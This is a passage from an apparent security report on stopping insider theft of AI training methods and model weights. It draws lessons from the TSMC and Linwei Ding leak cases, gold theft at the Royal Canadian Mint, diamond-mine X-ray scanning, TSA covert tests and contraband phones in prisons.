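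The information went to the FBI, so the case shows what a foreign government could have received, not harm that occurred. It also reveals little about searches at the agency's doors, because investigators were already watching Laatsch and may have let the notes leave the building to see where he took them.

Copying by hand is a realistic way to steal a method or a key, but it is too slow to be a good way to steal code. At 20 words a minute, or about 120 characters, a one-page account of a training method takes 33 minutes to copy. The 30,000-line training pipeline used as an example earlier would take about 167 hours, or 21 working days.

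### The photographs of TSMC's screens

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC as a yield engineer, trying to raise the share of usable chips. He then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about etching machines, according to the Taipei Times (2026). He wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which makes its newest generation of chips.

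The colleagues had permission to open the files and could do so away from the office. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a legal scholar's review of the case, cites press reports that they met Chen at a Starbucks in Hsinchu, logged in remotely and let him photograph their screens. Chen reportedly also took more than 400 photographs at home while he still worked for TSMC.

Reports vary widely on how many photographs were taken. TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) gave more than 700, while Taiwan News gave 700 from one engineer's screen and 300 from another's. All About Industries' *TSMC Espionage* mentioned only twelve pages, which contained secrets that Taiwan classes as national key technology. The low figure may therefore count only the most sensitive pages, and the higher figures may count everything Chen photographed. At 4 KB of text each, 700 photographs would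 hold 2.8 MB, more than twice the size of the example pipeline.

TSMC has not explained publicly how it discovered the theft. According to the press reports that 章 cites, its systems record who opens which file, when, from where, on what device and for how long. Chen avoided one alert, but page clicks at unusually regular intervals set off another. Security footage from the café then showed Chen photographing the screen page by page. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定* (2026), a detention order issued in March, supports part of this account because it lists TSMC's monitoring records among the evidence against another employee.

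Photographing a document leaves no trace on a company's network, but opening it does. An AI developer could watch for the same pattern in files that describe its training methods. The difficulty is false alarms. If software wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of 2,000 researchers each week, security staff would have to investigate ten innocent people a week, or 520 a year. At two hours each, that is about half of one person's job, which seems a reasonable amount of work to protect secrets that no door search can cover.

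TSMC filed its complaint on July 8, 2025, between 18 months and two years after Chen's first requests. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison for photographing files on four occasions and receiving them once from a serving employee, Chen Wei-chieh (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). Chen Wei-chieh received six years. Two other engineers, who had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness, received three and two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reported that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on July 30, 2026.

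The sentences are long for a leak that seems to have been contained. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent, and that both companies were suppliers, not competitors. The court based its reasoning on the risk of a wider leak.

In a separate TSMC dispute, a senior vice president who retired in July 2025 allegedly took dozens of boxes of his own paper notes on the 2-nanometer process. He had joined Intel, a competitor, by the end of October, and TSMC sued him in November. A guard would almost certainly notice dozens of boxes, but might not dare to stop one of the company's most senior people. 章 argues that companies find it hardest to enforce secrecy rules on senior staff, who can also do the most damage.

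### Linwei Ding's uploads

Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the systems that run AI in its data centers. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. During the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he later founded another.

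Ding could steal detailed information about a compute hall without entering one, because he had legitimate access to the files and used a work laptop and an internet connection. Google's metal detectors and hard-drive tracking therefore didn't apply to him.

In December 2023 Google noticed some of Ding's later uploads and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began.

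Investigators also found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made it look as though he was at work. The SL5 draft's entrance with two interlocking doors could make this harder if the site also checks that each badge belongs to the person holding it, but it would not have stopped the uploads.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to ten.

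### Which controls would have helped

| Case | Phone ban | Exit search | Print control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira | No, he took the photographs at home | Possibly, if guards looked for paper on every shift | Yes for printouts, no for text he copied out |
| Laatsch | No | Only if guards also searched clothing | No |
| TSMC photographs | Not if it applied only on company premises | No | No |
| Ding | No | No | No |

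A phone ban would not have stopped any of these leaks, but it can still make leaking harder. Secure rooms like those where Teixeira and Laatsch worked already exclude personal phones, and both men reportedly used paper instead, which takes longer and gives colleagues more chances to notice. If Teixeira could have photographed his screen, he would not have needed to print anything.

The TSMC case shows that a phone ban has to cover every place where someone can open the secret documents. Banning phones in an office achieves little if researchers can read the same documents in a café. The SL5 draft's Red Zones deal with this, but mainly for weights. A developer wanting the same protection for its methods would have to stop staff from reading the most sensitive documents at home. Many researchers would dislike this, so it makes sense only for a small set of documents.

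Searching people for paper is harder than searching them for phones. Metal detectors don't respond to paper, and a guard who finds a page of notes may not be able to tell whether it describes a training method. Guards wouldn't have to judge if no paper could leave the room, but they would have to search clothing to enforce that rule fully, and few employers would do that to their staff every day.

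A cheaper option is to ban personal paper from the room and issue numbered notebooks that stay there. Staff can count the notebooks and their pages at the end of a shift. As with a phone ban, colleagues could report a breach without guessing at motives. At Otis, people who saw Teixeira taking notes had to judge whether he had a legitimate reason, and some assumed he did. Reports should go to someone outside the team, since the unit at Otis failed to act on what it knew.

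Print control is the measure most clearly missing in the Teixeira case. A system that logged each print job under the user's name would probably have shown a network technician printing intelligence reports at night, if someone had read the logs. A compute hall can have no printers, because technicians can read manuals on site-owned tablets. Research offices may need printers, but could require a second person's approval to print the most sensitive documents.

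The Pentagon responded to Teixeira's leak partly by ordering equipment that detects electronic devices in secure rooms. Such equipment can't find a printout, so it would not have stopped the method he used.

### The thefts that nobody discovers

These cases include only discovered thefts, so they are not a representative sample. Three of the four became known mainly through what the person did outside the workplace. Teixeira posted documents where others could copy them, Laatsch allegedly made an unsolicited offer of documents to a government, and Ding promoted a startup in public. The fourth was detected by TSMC's monitoring. Someone who memorized a training method and quietly told one buyer would probably not appear in any list of cases.

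Unequal discovery rates can badly distort comparisons between methods. Suppose insiders commit ten thefts over a network and ten by handwriting, and employers discover half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public record would contain five network thefts and one by handwriting. Handwriting would seem to account for a sixth of all thefts, although its true share is half. Correcting for this would require the discovery rates, which nobody knows.

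The record also makes door controls look less effective than they are. It leaves out people who gave up their plans because of a search, and it may leave out some whom guards caught on the first attempt and employers quietly dismissed. Even known participants can be missing from the list of convictions. For example, Taiwanese prosecutors closed the case of another TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, because he had not intended the secrets for use abroad and TSMC had not filed a complaint against him.

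Delays before discovery are probably also longer than the recorded cases suggest. The Teixeira, Chen and Ding cases each went on for between one and two years, but a theft that began in 2022 and takes ten years to discover can't be in the record yet. An employer that deletes its access logs after a year would have lost much of the evidence in all three cases. Logs for the most sensitive files are small, so a developer could keep them for a decade at little cost.

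A developer could get better evidence by reviewing the logs of randomly chosen former employees. If a review of 300 people found no thefts, the developer could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of former employees had committed one, as long as the reviewers would recognize a theft in the logs. The reviewers would probably miss someone who took notes during ordinary work. The developer could include marked sheets of paper in its tests with planted objects to learn how often guards would find such notes.

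## Searching workers on the way out: the Royal Canadian Mint and diamond mines

Some employers whose staff handle small valuables search those staff every time they leave. At the Royal Canadian Mint in Ottawa, a worker who was stealing gold repeatedly set off a metal detector, and guards let him go each time. Diamond mines need a different machine because diamonds contain no metal. Compute halls face both problems, since a drive is mostly metal and a memory card contains very little.

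### Twenty-eight alarms at the Mint

Leston Lawrence worked at the Mint from 2008 until March 2015. He purified gold that the Mint had bought, making small discs called pucks in the process, and sometimes worked alone and out of view of the cameras, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Mint employee who hid stolen gold in his rectum convicted of theft* (2016). Everyone leaving the secure area walked through an archway metal detector like those at airports. If it sounded, a guard checked the person with a hand-held metal detector, or wand.

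Lawrence set off the archway 28 times between December 15, 2014 and March 2, 2015, and guards cleared him with the wand each time. Canadian Coin News' *Former Mint refinery operator stuck with five charges following ongoing theft* calls this a period of 41 days, which is probably the number of days he worked, since the dates are 11 weeks apart. No other employee without a metal implant set off the archway as often. Tests showed that the wands weren't sensitive enough to find metal inside a person's body, where the judge concluded Lawrence had carried the gold.

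A bank employee noticed the thefts before the Mint did. In February 2015 Lawrence asked to cash two checks worth C$15,200 from a gold dealer and said he had sold "gold nuggets". The bank told the police, who put him under surveillance, found four pucks in his safe deposit box and seized another that he had sold to the dealer. Sales records showed 18 pucks. Including the four in the box, the total was 22 pucks of 210 grams each, or about 4.6 kg.

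In November 2016 Judge Peter Doody convicted Lawrence of theft and related crimes and valued the 22 pucks at C$165,451.14. The evidence was circumstantial, with no witness or video of him taking the gold. He received 30 months in prison. In *R. v. Lawrence* (2018), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld an order to repay C$190,000, the gold's value at sentencing, but reduced a separate fine to C$130,206.19, the amount he had received for the gold.

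After the sentencing, Lawrence's lawyer said that the Mint still didn't know it had lost anything, according to CTV Ottawa's *Mint gold smuggler gets 30-month sentence* (2017). A defense lawyer has reason to stress this, but the Mint hadn't raised the alarm. Metal loses weight as a refinery removes impurities, so a small theft may look like an ordinary processing loss.

### What the guards could have done with the alarms

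The follow-up check was the weakest part of the Mint's search. In a two-stage search, guards find an object only if the detector sounds and the follow-up check then locates it, so a sensitive archway achieves little if guards dismiss its alarms using a much weaker device. Suppose the archway sounds for a puck nine times in ten, but the wand finds the puck only once in a hundred. The chance of catching the thief is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent.

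The Mint could also have counted each employee's alarms. Lawrence's 28 alarms in 41 working days were a very unusual record, although a single alarm means little. There were more alarms than pucks, so if he took one puck at a time, some of his alarms were not thefts.

An innocent person who sets off the archway on 5 percent of exits would average about two alarms in 41 exits. The chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 38,000. Even among 500 innocent employees, the chance that anyone would reach ten is only about 1 percent. Lawrence set off the archway on about two days in three, so a rule requiring a better search after ten alarms would have applied to him after about 15 working days.

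Real alarms aren't quite this random, because someone with a hip implant or steel-toed boots may set off the detector every day. Guards need to record known causes like these and look for people whose alarms have no explanation. The record would contain medical information, so only a few people should be able to read it.

### How a metal detector works

The coils in a walk-through detector produce a rapidly changing magnetic field, which drives small electric currents in any metal that passes through. Those currents produce a weak magnetic field of their own. Receiving coils pick this up, and the detector sounds if the signal is strong enough. Iron and most steels also disturb the field directly because they are magnetic.

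The strength of the signal depends on an object's size, material and orientation, and on its distance from the coils (Paulter, 2003, *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection*, a test standard for the US Department of Justice). Shape also matters, because the currents flow in loops and a wide, unbroken piece of metal has more room for them.

An object's size strongly affects its signal. In a thin metal disc in a slowly changing field, the current at any point grows with the distance from the center, and the contribution of each ring of current grows with the area it encloses. The total signal is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so a disc ten times as wide gives a signal 10,000 times as strong. The signal rises less steeply with size for thicker objects and faster fields, but small objects still give much weaker signals.

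A microSD card is about 15 mm long and weighs less than half a gram. It is mostly plastic and silicon, with metal only in thin, narrow tracks. A phone is about ten times as long and contains a battery and often a metal frame. Server drives usually have metal cases. A detector that reliably finds phones and drives may therefore miss a microSD card.

### What the test standards cover

Paulter's standard sorts detectors by the smallest object they must find. The large class covers handguns, and the medium class covers knives with blades longer than 7.5 cm. The small class covers items that could injure someone or defeat a security device, and its test objects are a handcuff key, a small stainless steel knife and a screwdriver bit. All three contain far more metal than a memory card, so passing the small-class test does not show that a detector can find a card.

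In the test, a machine moves each object through the archway at many positions and in several orientations to find the combination that gives the weakest signal. The detector must then sound on all 50 of 50 passes with that combination. Paulter describes this as a detection probability of 100 percent, but a detector with a true rate of 94 percent would still pass the test about one time in 20. The test also doesn't cover the guard who responds to the alarm.

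The false alarm test is much looser. For the large class, the machine passes everyday items such as a watch, a belt buckle, keys and eight coins through the detector, which may sound on up to five of 25 passes. Medium-class detectors have to ignore only eyeglasses and a buckle. The small class has no such test, presumably because a detector sensitive enough to find a handcuff key will also react to a pocketful of coins. An operator who turned up the sensitivity to look for memory cards would get even more false alarms.

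A newer standard, GlobalSpec's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (November 2022), covers detectors that find metal contraband hidden on people. It still leaves out objects with almost no metal, so a hall operator needs to test a detector with the storage devices that staff could carry.

### Clothing without pockets

Cash-handling centers, where staff count and sort banknotes, can't rely on metal detectors either. They commonly have staff change into overalls without pockets before entering. Cameras cover the counting tables, and a worker who reaches inside their overalls stands out.

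This would suit a compute hall. Paulter's field tests use a "clean tester", someone with no coins, buckle, keys, metal-framed glasses or hearing aid, because any of these could significantly alter the signal. Staff in site clothing would be much closer to clean testers, so an operator could make the detector more sensitive and still stop fewer innocent people than if staff wore their own clothes.

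The cost of pocketless clothing is modest. Five sets each for 400 workers, at $40 a set, would come to $80,000, plus laundry and the time people spend changing. Technicians could keep screws and small tools on a tray or cart that stays in the hall. Pocketless clothing wouldn't stop a determined thief, but it would remove the excuse that a drive or card had been forgotten in a pocket.

### X-ray scanners at diamond mines

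The diamond company De Beers developed a full-body X-ray scanner in the 1990s because workers were carrying stones out inside their bodies, according to TimesLIVE's *Scanner boon for medics* (2014). The machine, called Scannex, shows hard material such as a diamond in under ten seconds. Engineering News' *Scanner radiation concerns nothing but 'scare stories'* reported that it would replace slow and invasive strip searches at mines in Botswana.

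Those mines belong to Debswana, which De Beers and the government of Botswana jointly own. Debswana planned to install ten scanners. De Beers was already using them at all its mines in South Africa and Namibia, according to Mmegi's *Debswana undertakes review of Scannex X-ray machines*. Debswana spokesperson Rachel Mothibatsela said in *X-ray tech to curb theft at Botswana mines* (Maramwidze, 2013) that the company's physical searches could not find every stone hidden inside a person's body.

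In Mining Weekly's *Scanners to combat diamond theft at Debswana mines*, Mothibatsela also said that criminal syndicates put up money to infiltrate the mines and coerced employees into working with them. A coerced worker is in a similar position to an insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Searches may deter such a worker less than they would deter a lone thief, because refusing the syndicate is also dangerous.

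A scanner doesn't necessarily reduce the number of guards a mine needs. *Debswana introduces controversial scannex technology* (Dube, 2014) reported that Adrian Gale, who managed three of the mines, expected to hire more security staff because the machines needed more people than the existing searches did. A hospital version of the scanner cost 1.1 million rand in 2014, or about $100,000. Over several years, the wages of the people who run a scanner and study its images would probably exceed its price.

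The scanners' effect on theft is hard to measure. A mine can't know how many diamonds are in its ore before sorting, so a stone stolen before then doesn't show up as missing. If guards find fewer stones after a scanner is installed, workers may be stealing less, or they may have found another way to get stones out. De Beers was willing to pay for scanners across its mines, which suggests that it considered the losses serious but doesn't show how large they were.

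### Dose limits and random selection

Transmission X-rays pass through the body, so each scan gives the worker a small dose of radiation. The dose is measured in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. At Debswana the limit was 1 mSv a year for each person, the same as the international limit for the public, according to Mining Weekly. The international limit for people who work with radiation, such as radiographers, is 20 mSv. Each scanner had a meter that measured the X-rays used in every scan, and an independent company managed the records.

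The manufacturer's brochure, *advanced security imaging technology* (2012), compares the radiation from one scan to that from a two-hour international flight. Passengers at cruising altitude typically receive about 3 to 5 microsieverts an hour, which would put a scan at 6 to 10 microsieverts. The dose is tiny, but it adds up for someone who is scanned at the end of every shift.

Each scan delivers 6 to 10 microsieverts, so a worker would reach the annual limit of 1 mSv after 100 to 166 scans. Someone who works 250 shifts a year could be scanned on at most about 40 to 66 percent of exits. The mine has to choose whom to scan each time, and the choice should be random so that nobody can predict it. A machine should make the selection, because a guard may avoid picking friends or senior staff.

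The operator also has to scan a small enough share of exits that nobody reaches the annual dose limit early. Scanning 30 percent of exits would mean about 75 scans per person a year, or 0.45 to 0.75 mSv. If each scan finds a hidden object 80 percent of the time, the chance of detecting one on any given exit would be 24 percent.

Security scans, unlike medical X-rays, have no health benefit for the person scanned, so the Government of Canada's *Whole body X-ray transmission security scanner radiation protection guidance* calls for operators to justify using a scanner and then to limit the dose. The scanners common in Canada take 8 to 16 seconds and filter out low-energy X-rays, which would add to the dose without improving the image.

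Routine X-rays of people would be hard to justify in most compute halls, because they expose people to radiation and a hall has other ways to deter theft. It can remove ports and encrypt drives, which makes a memory card much less useful to a thief, whereas a diamond mine can't change the fact that its stones are small and easy to pick up.

X-raying bags and toolboxes is easier to defend. *General guidelines with regard to Cabinet and Conveyor Belt X Ray Scanners* (2019), from South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, reports that scanner operators receive well below 1 mSv a year from their work. The regulator doesn't require them to be monitored as radiation workers. It also considers the exposure of scanned items too low to damage them, which matters for technicians carrying electronic test equipment.

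### X-rays compared with millimeter waves

Many airports use millimeter-wave scanners, which send out weak radio waves that pass through most clothing and reflect off the skin and anything lying against it. The scanners don't use X-rays, so there is no annual radiation dose to track. Software can mark a suspicious area on a generic outline, so the guard doesn't see an image of the person's body.

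These scanners can find plastic, paper or ceramic objects under clothing, but not inside the body. Diamond mines and some prisons use transmission X-rays because they show the inside of the body.

| Method | What it responds to | Dose per search | Main limit for a compute hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Metal on or inside the body | None | Weak response to memory cards, and alarms from buckles and implants |
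| Millimeter-wave scanner | Objects under clothing, with or without metal | None | Can't see inside the body, and folds in clothing can cause alarms |
| Transmission X-ray scanner | Dense material on or inside the body | About 6 to 10 microsieverts, estimated from the brochure | Annual dose limit, and somebody has to study each image |
| Search by hand | Whatever the guard sees or feels | None | Depends on the guard's care, and is the most intrusive for staff |

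For everyday use in a hall, the best combination is probably a millimeter-wave scanner and pocketless clothing. The scanner can detect things that a metal detector would miss, and plain clothing should reduce false alarms. It is uncertain how well the scanner would find something as small as a memory card, so the operator should test that before buying one.

The Mint had no follow-up check for unexplained alarms, and an X-ray scanner could still serve as one. If each worker had a false alarm on 5 percent of 250 exits a year, each would be scanned 12 or 13 times, at most about an eighth of the annual limit. Workers who have metal implants or are pregnant would need a different follow-up. Local law determines whether an employer may demand any of these searches.

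### Covert tests at US airports

The best-known results on how well guards find hidden objects come from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. In 2015 undercover testers from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In one test the metal detector sounded but the follow-up pat-down missed a fake explosive on the tester's body, the same kind of failure as at the Mint.

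Three detections in 70 tests is about 4 percent. If the tests were a fair sample, the true detection rate is plausibly between 1 and 12 percent, and even 12 percent would be poor.

Whether the sample was fair depends partly on who the testers were. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, testified in *TSA* that his office's testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training. TSA's chief had told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly where the weaknesses were. That remark, quoted by Fishel and colleagues, could make the 2015 failures seem less worrying, but it described a different team. The auditors ran tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results, and found failures in the technology, the procedures and the screeners' work.

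Roth could not confirm the figure of 67 out of 70 because the results were classified. The number comes from officials who had been briefed on the report and spoke to journalists. What is known about a later round in 2017, in which screeners failed more than half the time, also comes from briefed officials who spoke to journalists. One source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80 percent, an improvement on 2015. GAO's *Aviation Security* reviewed TSA's own covert testing in 2019, but the public version left out the results.

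This secrecy makes it hard to know how well screeners do now. CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* quoted TSA's administrator in September 2026 as saying the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats. He also described plans to replace walk-through metal detectors with walk-through body scanners. The agency has published no figures that would let outsiders check the improvement.

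Secrecy can also keep security flaws from being fixed. The inspector general issued another classified audit in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Almost five months later, TSA still hadn't formally responded to the recommendations. An AI developer has good reason to keep its test results from most employees, but the manager who trains the guards has to see them.

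Airports are only a rough guide to compute halls. Their screeners look for weapons and explosives among crowds of strangers with luggage, and TSA handles more than 1.8 million passengers a day. A hall might have a few hundred exits a day by similarly dressed people, so its guards have more time and a simpler job. But workers pass the same guards every day and can learn their habits. The airport results show that a well-funded checkpoint can miss most of what testers carry through it, so an operator shouldn't assume a high detection probability without testing.

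### Ten trips through the same search

If a hall has 500 exits a day and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 25 innocent people need a second search each day. At three minutes each, these searches take 75 minutes of guard time, mostly at the end of a shift, when everyone wants to go home. Guards are then strongly tempted to rush the second search.

Now suppose guards have a 30 percent chance of catching a thief on each trip. If the trips are independent, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the thief gets through ten trips in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so the guards have about a 97 percent chance of catching the thief by the tenth trip.

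The Mint case shows why repeated searches should not be assumed to be independent. According to the judge, Lawrence exploited gaps in the Mint's security on 22 separate occasions. If each search had an independent 30 percent chance of detecting him, his chance of getting through all 22 would have been about 1 in 2,500. Either the true chance of detection was much lower than 30 percent, or the outcomes were linked. They almost certainly were linked, because he carried the same kind of object past the same kind of wand each time, so whatever caused one miss would also cause the next.

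The effect on the arithmetic is large. In each row below, thieves have an average 30 percent chance of being detected on the first trip, but they differ in how easily this search can find what they carry.

| How the risk varies between thieves | Caught on the first trip | Caught within ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Every thief has a 30% chance on each trip | 30% | 97% |
| Half have a 55% chance on each trip, and half have a 5% chance | 30% | 70% |
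| The search always finds what 30% of thieves carry, and never finds what the other 70% carry | 30% | 30% |

In the last case, nine more trips add nothing, because the search can't catch the thieves who remain. Tests with planted objects won't reveal this if the testers always use the same object. An operator needs to test several kinds of object and look at the result for each kind separately, since an average of 30 percent could describe any of the three rows.

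Changing the search at random makes the trips more independent. Random checks with the 8 percent chance of detection per exit from the earlier example would have given the Mint about an 84 percent chance of catching Lawrence over 22 trips. The extra check needs to work differently from the usual one, since a second guard with the same wand would have made little difference.

### Why copied data is harder to miss

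In 2018 an inventory check at the Mint revealed that two one-kilogram gold discs, worth about C$110,000, were missing, according to CTV News' *Mint employee fired after $110,000 worth of gold goes missing* (2018). The Mint fired one employee and called the police. Regular counting can therefore make up for a weak search at the door, at least when the stolen object is a finished item on the inventory.

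Counting doesn't detect copied data. If someone copies a model's weights onto a memory card, the original files are still on the server and none of the hall's equipment is missing. Counting reveals a stolen drive, but not a card the thief brought from home, because the card was never on the inventory. Searching people for blank storage on the way in is therefore as important as searching them on the way out.

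Data thieves may also need only one trip, whereas Lawrence made 22. If so, the guards have only the 30 percent chance of catching them shown in the first column of the table.

Catching a thief later also does less good when the thief has taken data. The police recovered five of Lawrence's pucks, and a court could put a price on the rest. Nobody can be sure that a data thief hasn't made another copy, so catching someone on the second trip may be too late. For a hall, the probability of detecting a thief on the first trip matters most.

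## Contraband phones in prisons

Prison staff find tens of thousands of contraband phones a year, even though a phone ban should be easier to enforce in a prison than anywhere else. Prisoners can't leave, officers can lawfully search them and their cells, and possession is usually a crime. Congress banned phones in federal prisons in 2010, and every US state has made them contraband, according to *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States.

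### What the seizure figures count

In the year to March 2026, staff in prisons in England and Wales found 15,375 phones in 11,916 incidents, according to the prison service (HMPPS, 2026). They also found 7,322 SIM cards. HMPPS's incident rates imply a prison population of about 87,000, so staff found roughly one phone for every six prisoners.

Staff found memory cards in only 985 incidents. The count may be low because prisoners have less use for a memory card than for a phone, or because a card is much easier to miss.

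The US figures are less reliable. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said in November 2026 that officers confiscate about 25,000 phones a year in state and local prisons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones* (2026). But the FCC had earlier cited a study in which 20 state prison systems recovered more than 25,000 phones in 2020. If Carr was using that figure, the national total must be higher.

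Oklahoma's count also suggests this. The state's prisons seized more than 4,000 phones between January and early October 2025, or one for every seven prisoners, according to KGOU's *Long Story Short* (2025). That would be about a sixth of Carr's national total, from one fairly small state. None of these figures covers federal prisons.

A seizure count depends on how many phones prisoners have and on how well officers search. The 15,375 phones found in England and Wales imply a total of about 31,000 if officers find half of all phones, or about 154,000 if they find a tenth. The number found fell by 3 percent from the previous year, which could mean less smuggling or worse searching. HMPPS similarly warns that an increase may only mean that staff found more of the phones that were there.

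Keith (2026), in *FCC to Vote on Prison Cell Phone Jamming Rule Thursday, Carr Says*, reports that Carr also said as many as 500,000 US inmates have access to a contraband phone. If five inmates shared each phone, there would be 100,000 phones, and officers would recover the equivalent of a quarter of them each year. Carr was arguing for a new power to block phones, so he had a reason to choose a high estimate.

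HMPPS has a better method for measuring drug use. Each month, prisons are supposed to test a random 5 percent of prisoners, or 10 percent in small prisons. The result doesn't depend on whom officers suspect, so it can show how common drug use is. In 2017–18, 21 percent of tests were positive. In 2025–26, however, too few prisons did enough tests for HMPPS to publish an estimate.

A compute hall could apply the same method to phones by thoroughly searching randomly chosen people as they enter and recording every result, including searches that find nothing. As with the review of former employees' logs, 300 searches that found nothing would give about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of people entering carried a phone the search could detect.

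### How phones get in

Phones reach prisoners through staff, visitors, the mail and new arrivals, who may hide them inside their bodies. People outside also throw them over the wall, sometimes inside hollowed-out footballs, or fly them in by drone. Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, down 13 percent. The figure includes every drone that staff saw in the restricted zone, whether or not it delivered anything, but not those that nobody noticed.

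HMI Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2025–26* describes drones carrying larger packages than before, with phones, memory sticks and chargers among the contents. In the long-term and high-security prisons, inspectors found poorly trained staff, broken security cameras and missing netting.

Nobody knows what share of contraband phones staff bring in. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* (Ramzan, Harries and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of a British government program to keep contraband out of prisons, provides the best available evidence. In it, the prison service's intelligence analysts said that some staff were still smuggling items in after the program began, but that it was impossible to know how many. Intelligence reports about staff had increased, but those reports also covered conflicts of interest and general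 misconduct.

The analysts also pointed out that closing other routes makes staff smuggling more profitable. If visitors bring in fewer phones, each phone inside is worth more, and prisoners can offer an officer more money to carry one. This happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when prisons restricted visits. The analysts thought it a realistic possibility that the rising cost of living would make some low-paid staff more willing to accept such offers.

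The program tried to counter this with 58 caseworkers based in prisons, 20 police investigators and training. In an online survey of 20 prisons, 69 percent of the staff who answered the question said they had become better at identifying corruption over the previous two years. But 35 percent thought the consequences for corrupt colleagues were inappropriate, and most of those said the punishment was inadequate. The 530 respondents were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and they could have included staff who were smuggling.

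### Airport-style searches of prison staff

The British program cost £100 million. Between December 2020 and March 2022, it introduced airport-style searches of staff and visitors at 42 men's prisons, using archway metal detectors, hand-held wands, drug detection dogs and extra staff. Seven more prisons received a reduced version because rebuilding their entrances would have cost too much. The original plan also included X-ray scanners for bags, but purchasing problems delayed them until after the research.

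Ramzan and colleagues could not measure how much the searches reduced smuggling. The government introduced the program across all closed men's prisons without a pilot, so there were no similar prisons without it to compare against. Installation was staggered over 15 months, which might have allowed a comparison between prisons that started early and those that started late. But there was no consistent measure of how much contraband got in, and the pandemic changed who was entering prisons at the same time.

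The findings in the Ministry of Justice's *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report* come mainly from interviews with 183 people, including prisoners and staff at 12 prisons. Some staff said that the searches stopped contraband when guards used them consistently, and that they deterred people from trying to bring it in. These opinions are useful, but staff can't see the phones that the searches miss.

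Many prisons did not carry out the searches consistently. Some reported using the new equipment all the time, and others reported never using it. The program had paid for extra staff to run the searches, but prisons could move them to other work and often did when they were short of people. Turnover made this worse. In the year to March 2023, almost 19 percent of support staff, the grade that often runs the gate, left the service, compared with about 11 percent before the pandemic. By then, 42 percent of those in post had less than two years' experience.

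A compute hall could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its guards also handle deliveries and escort visitors. The operator should therefore record when the search was fully staffed, as well as what it found. If the search runs on only 60 percent of shifts and finds a carried phone 80 percent of the time when it does run, the overall chance of finding the phone is 48 percent. That chance may be much lower for an employee who can see which shifts have no search.

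The searches also delayed staff arriving for work. Staff in many prisons had to wait while guards searched bags by hand, and at some sites the new equipment filled the waiting area, so people queued outside in bad weather. *Prisons* (Richards, 2025), a government answer to a parliamentary question, listed 54 high-risk sites with both metal detectors and X-ray baggage scanners. Prisons can also search officers by hand at random.

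### X-ray scans of prisoners

The same program installed 75 X-ray body scanners in 74 prisons, mostly near the area where prisoners arrive. Officers use them when they have intelligence or a reasonable suspicion that someone has hidden an object inside their body. By March 2024 the prisons had recorded 519,032 scans, of which 53,041, or about 10 percent, appeared to show a hidden object. Another 19,079 were inconclusive.

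The 10 percent figure is not the share of prisoners carrying contraband, because officers chose people they already suspected, which raises the rate, and some prisons counted repeat scans of the same person. A positive result means only that the officer thought the image showed something. Ramzan and colleagues had no record of how many of the 53,041 positive scans led to an actual object.

Staff reported that phones were easy to see in the images because they contain so much metal. Intelligence analysts then noticed more phones in parcels of property sent in for new prisoners, and thought the scanners might have pushed smugglers toward that route. If so, the scanners worked at reception, but the total number of phones may have fallen by less than the scan results suggest.

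Corrective Services NSW, the prison service of New South Wales, Australia, evaluated body scanners in *Full body x-ray scanners at NSW correctional centres* (Ross, Barkworth and Howard, 2024). The evaluation found evidence that the scanners had the "potential" to detect contraband with less intrusion than other searches, but it too did not claim a clear effect. Its interviews covered only ten officers and 11 inmates, all of whom supported the scanners. People may accept a scan more readily when the alternative is a strip search, which hall workers don't normally face.

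### Capturing calls and shutting phones off

Because searches miss so many phones, prisons also try to make the phones useless. The most common method in the United States is a managed access system, a small private cellular network that covers the prison. A phone inside connects to this network instead of the public one. The system checks each phone against an approved list, connects those on it to their usual carrier and blocks the rest.

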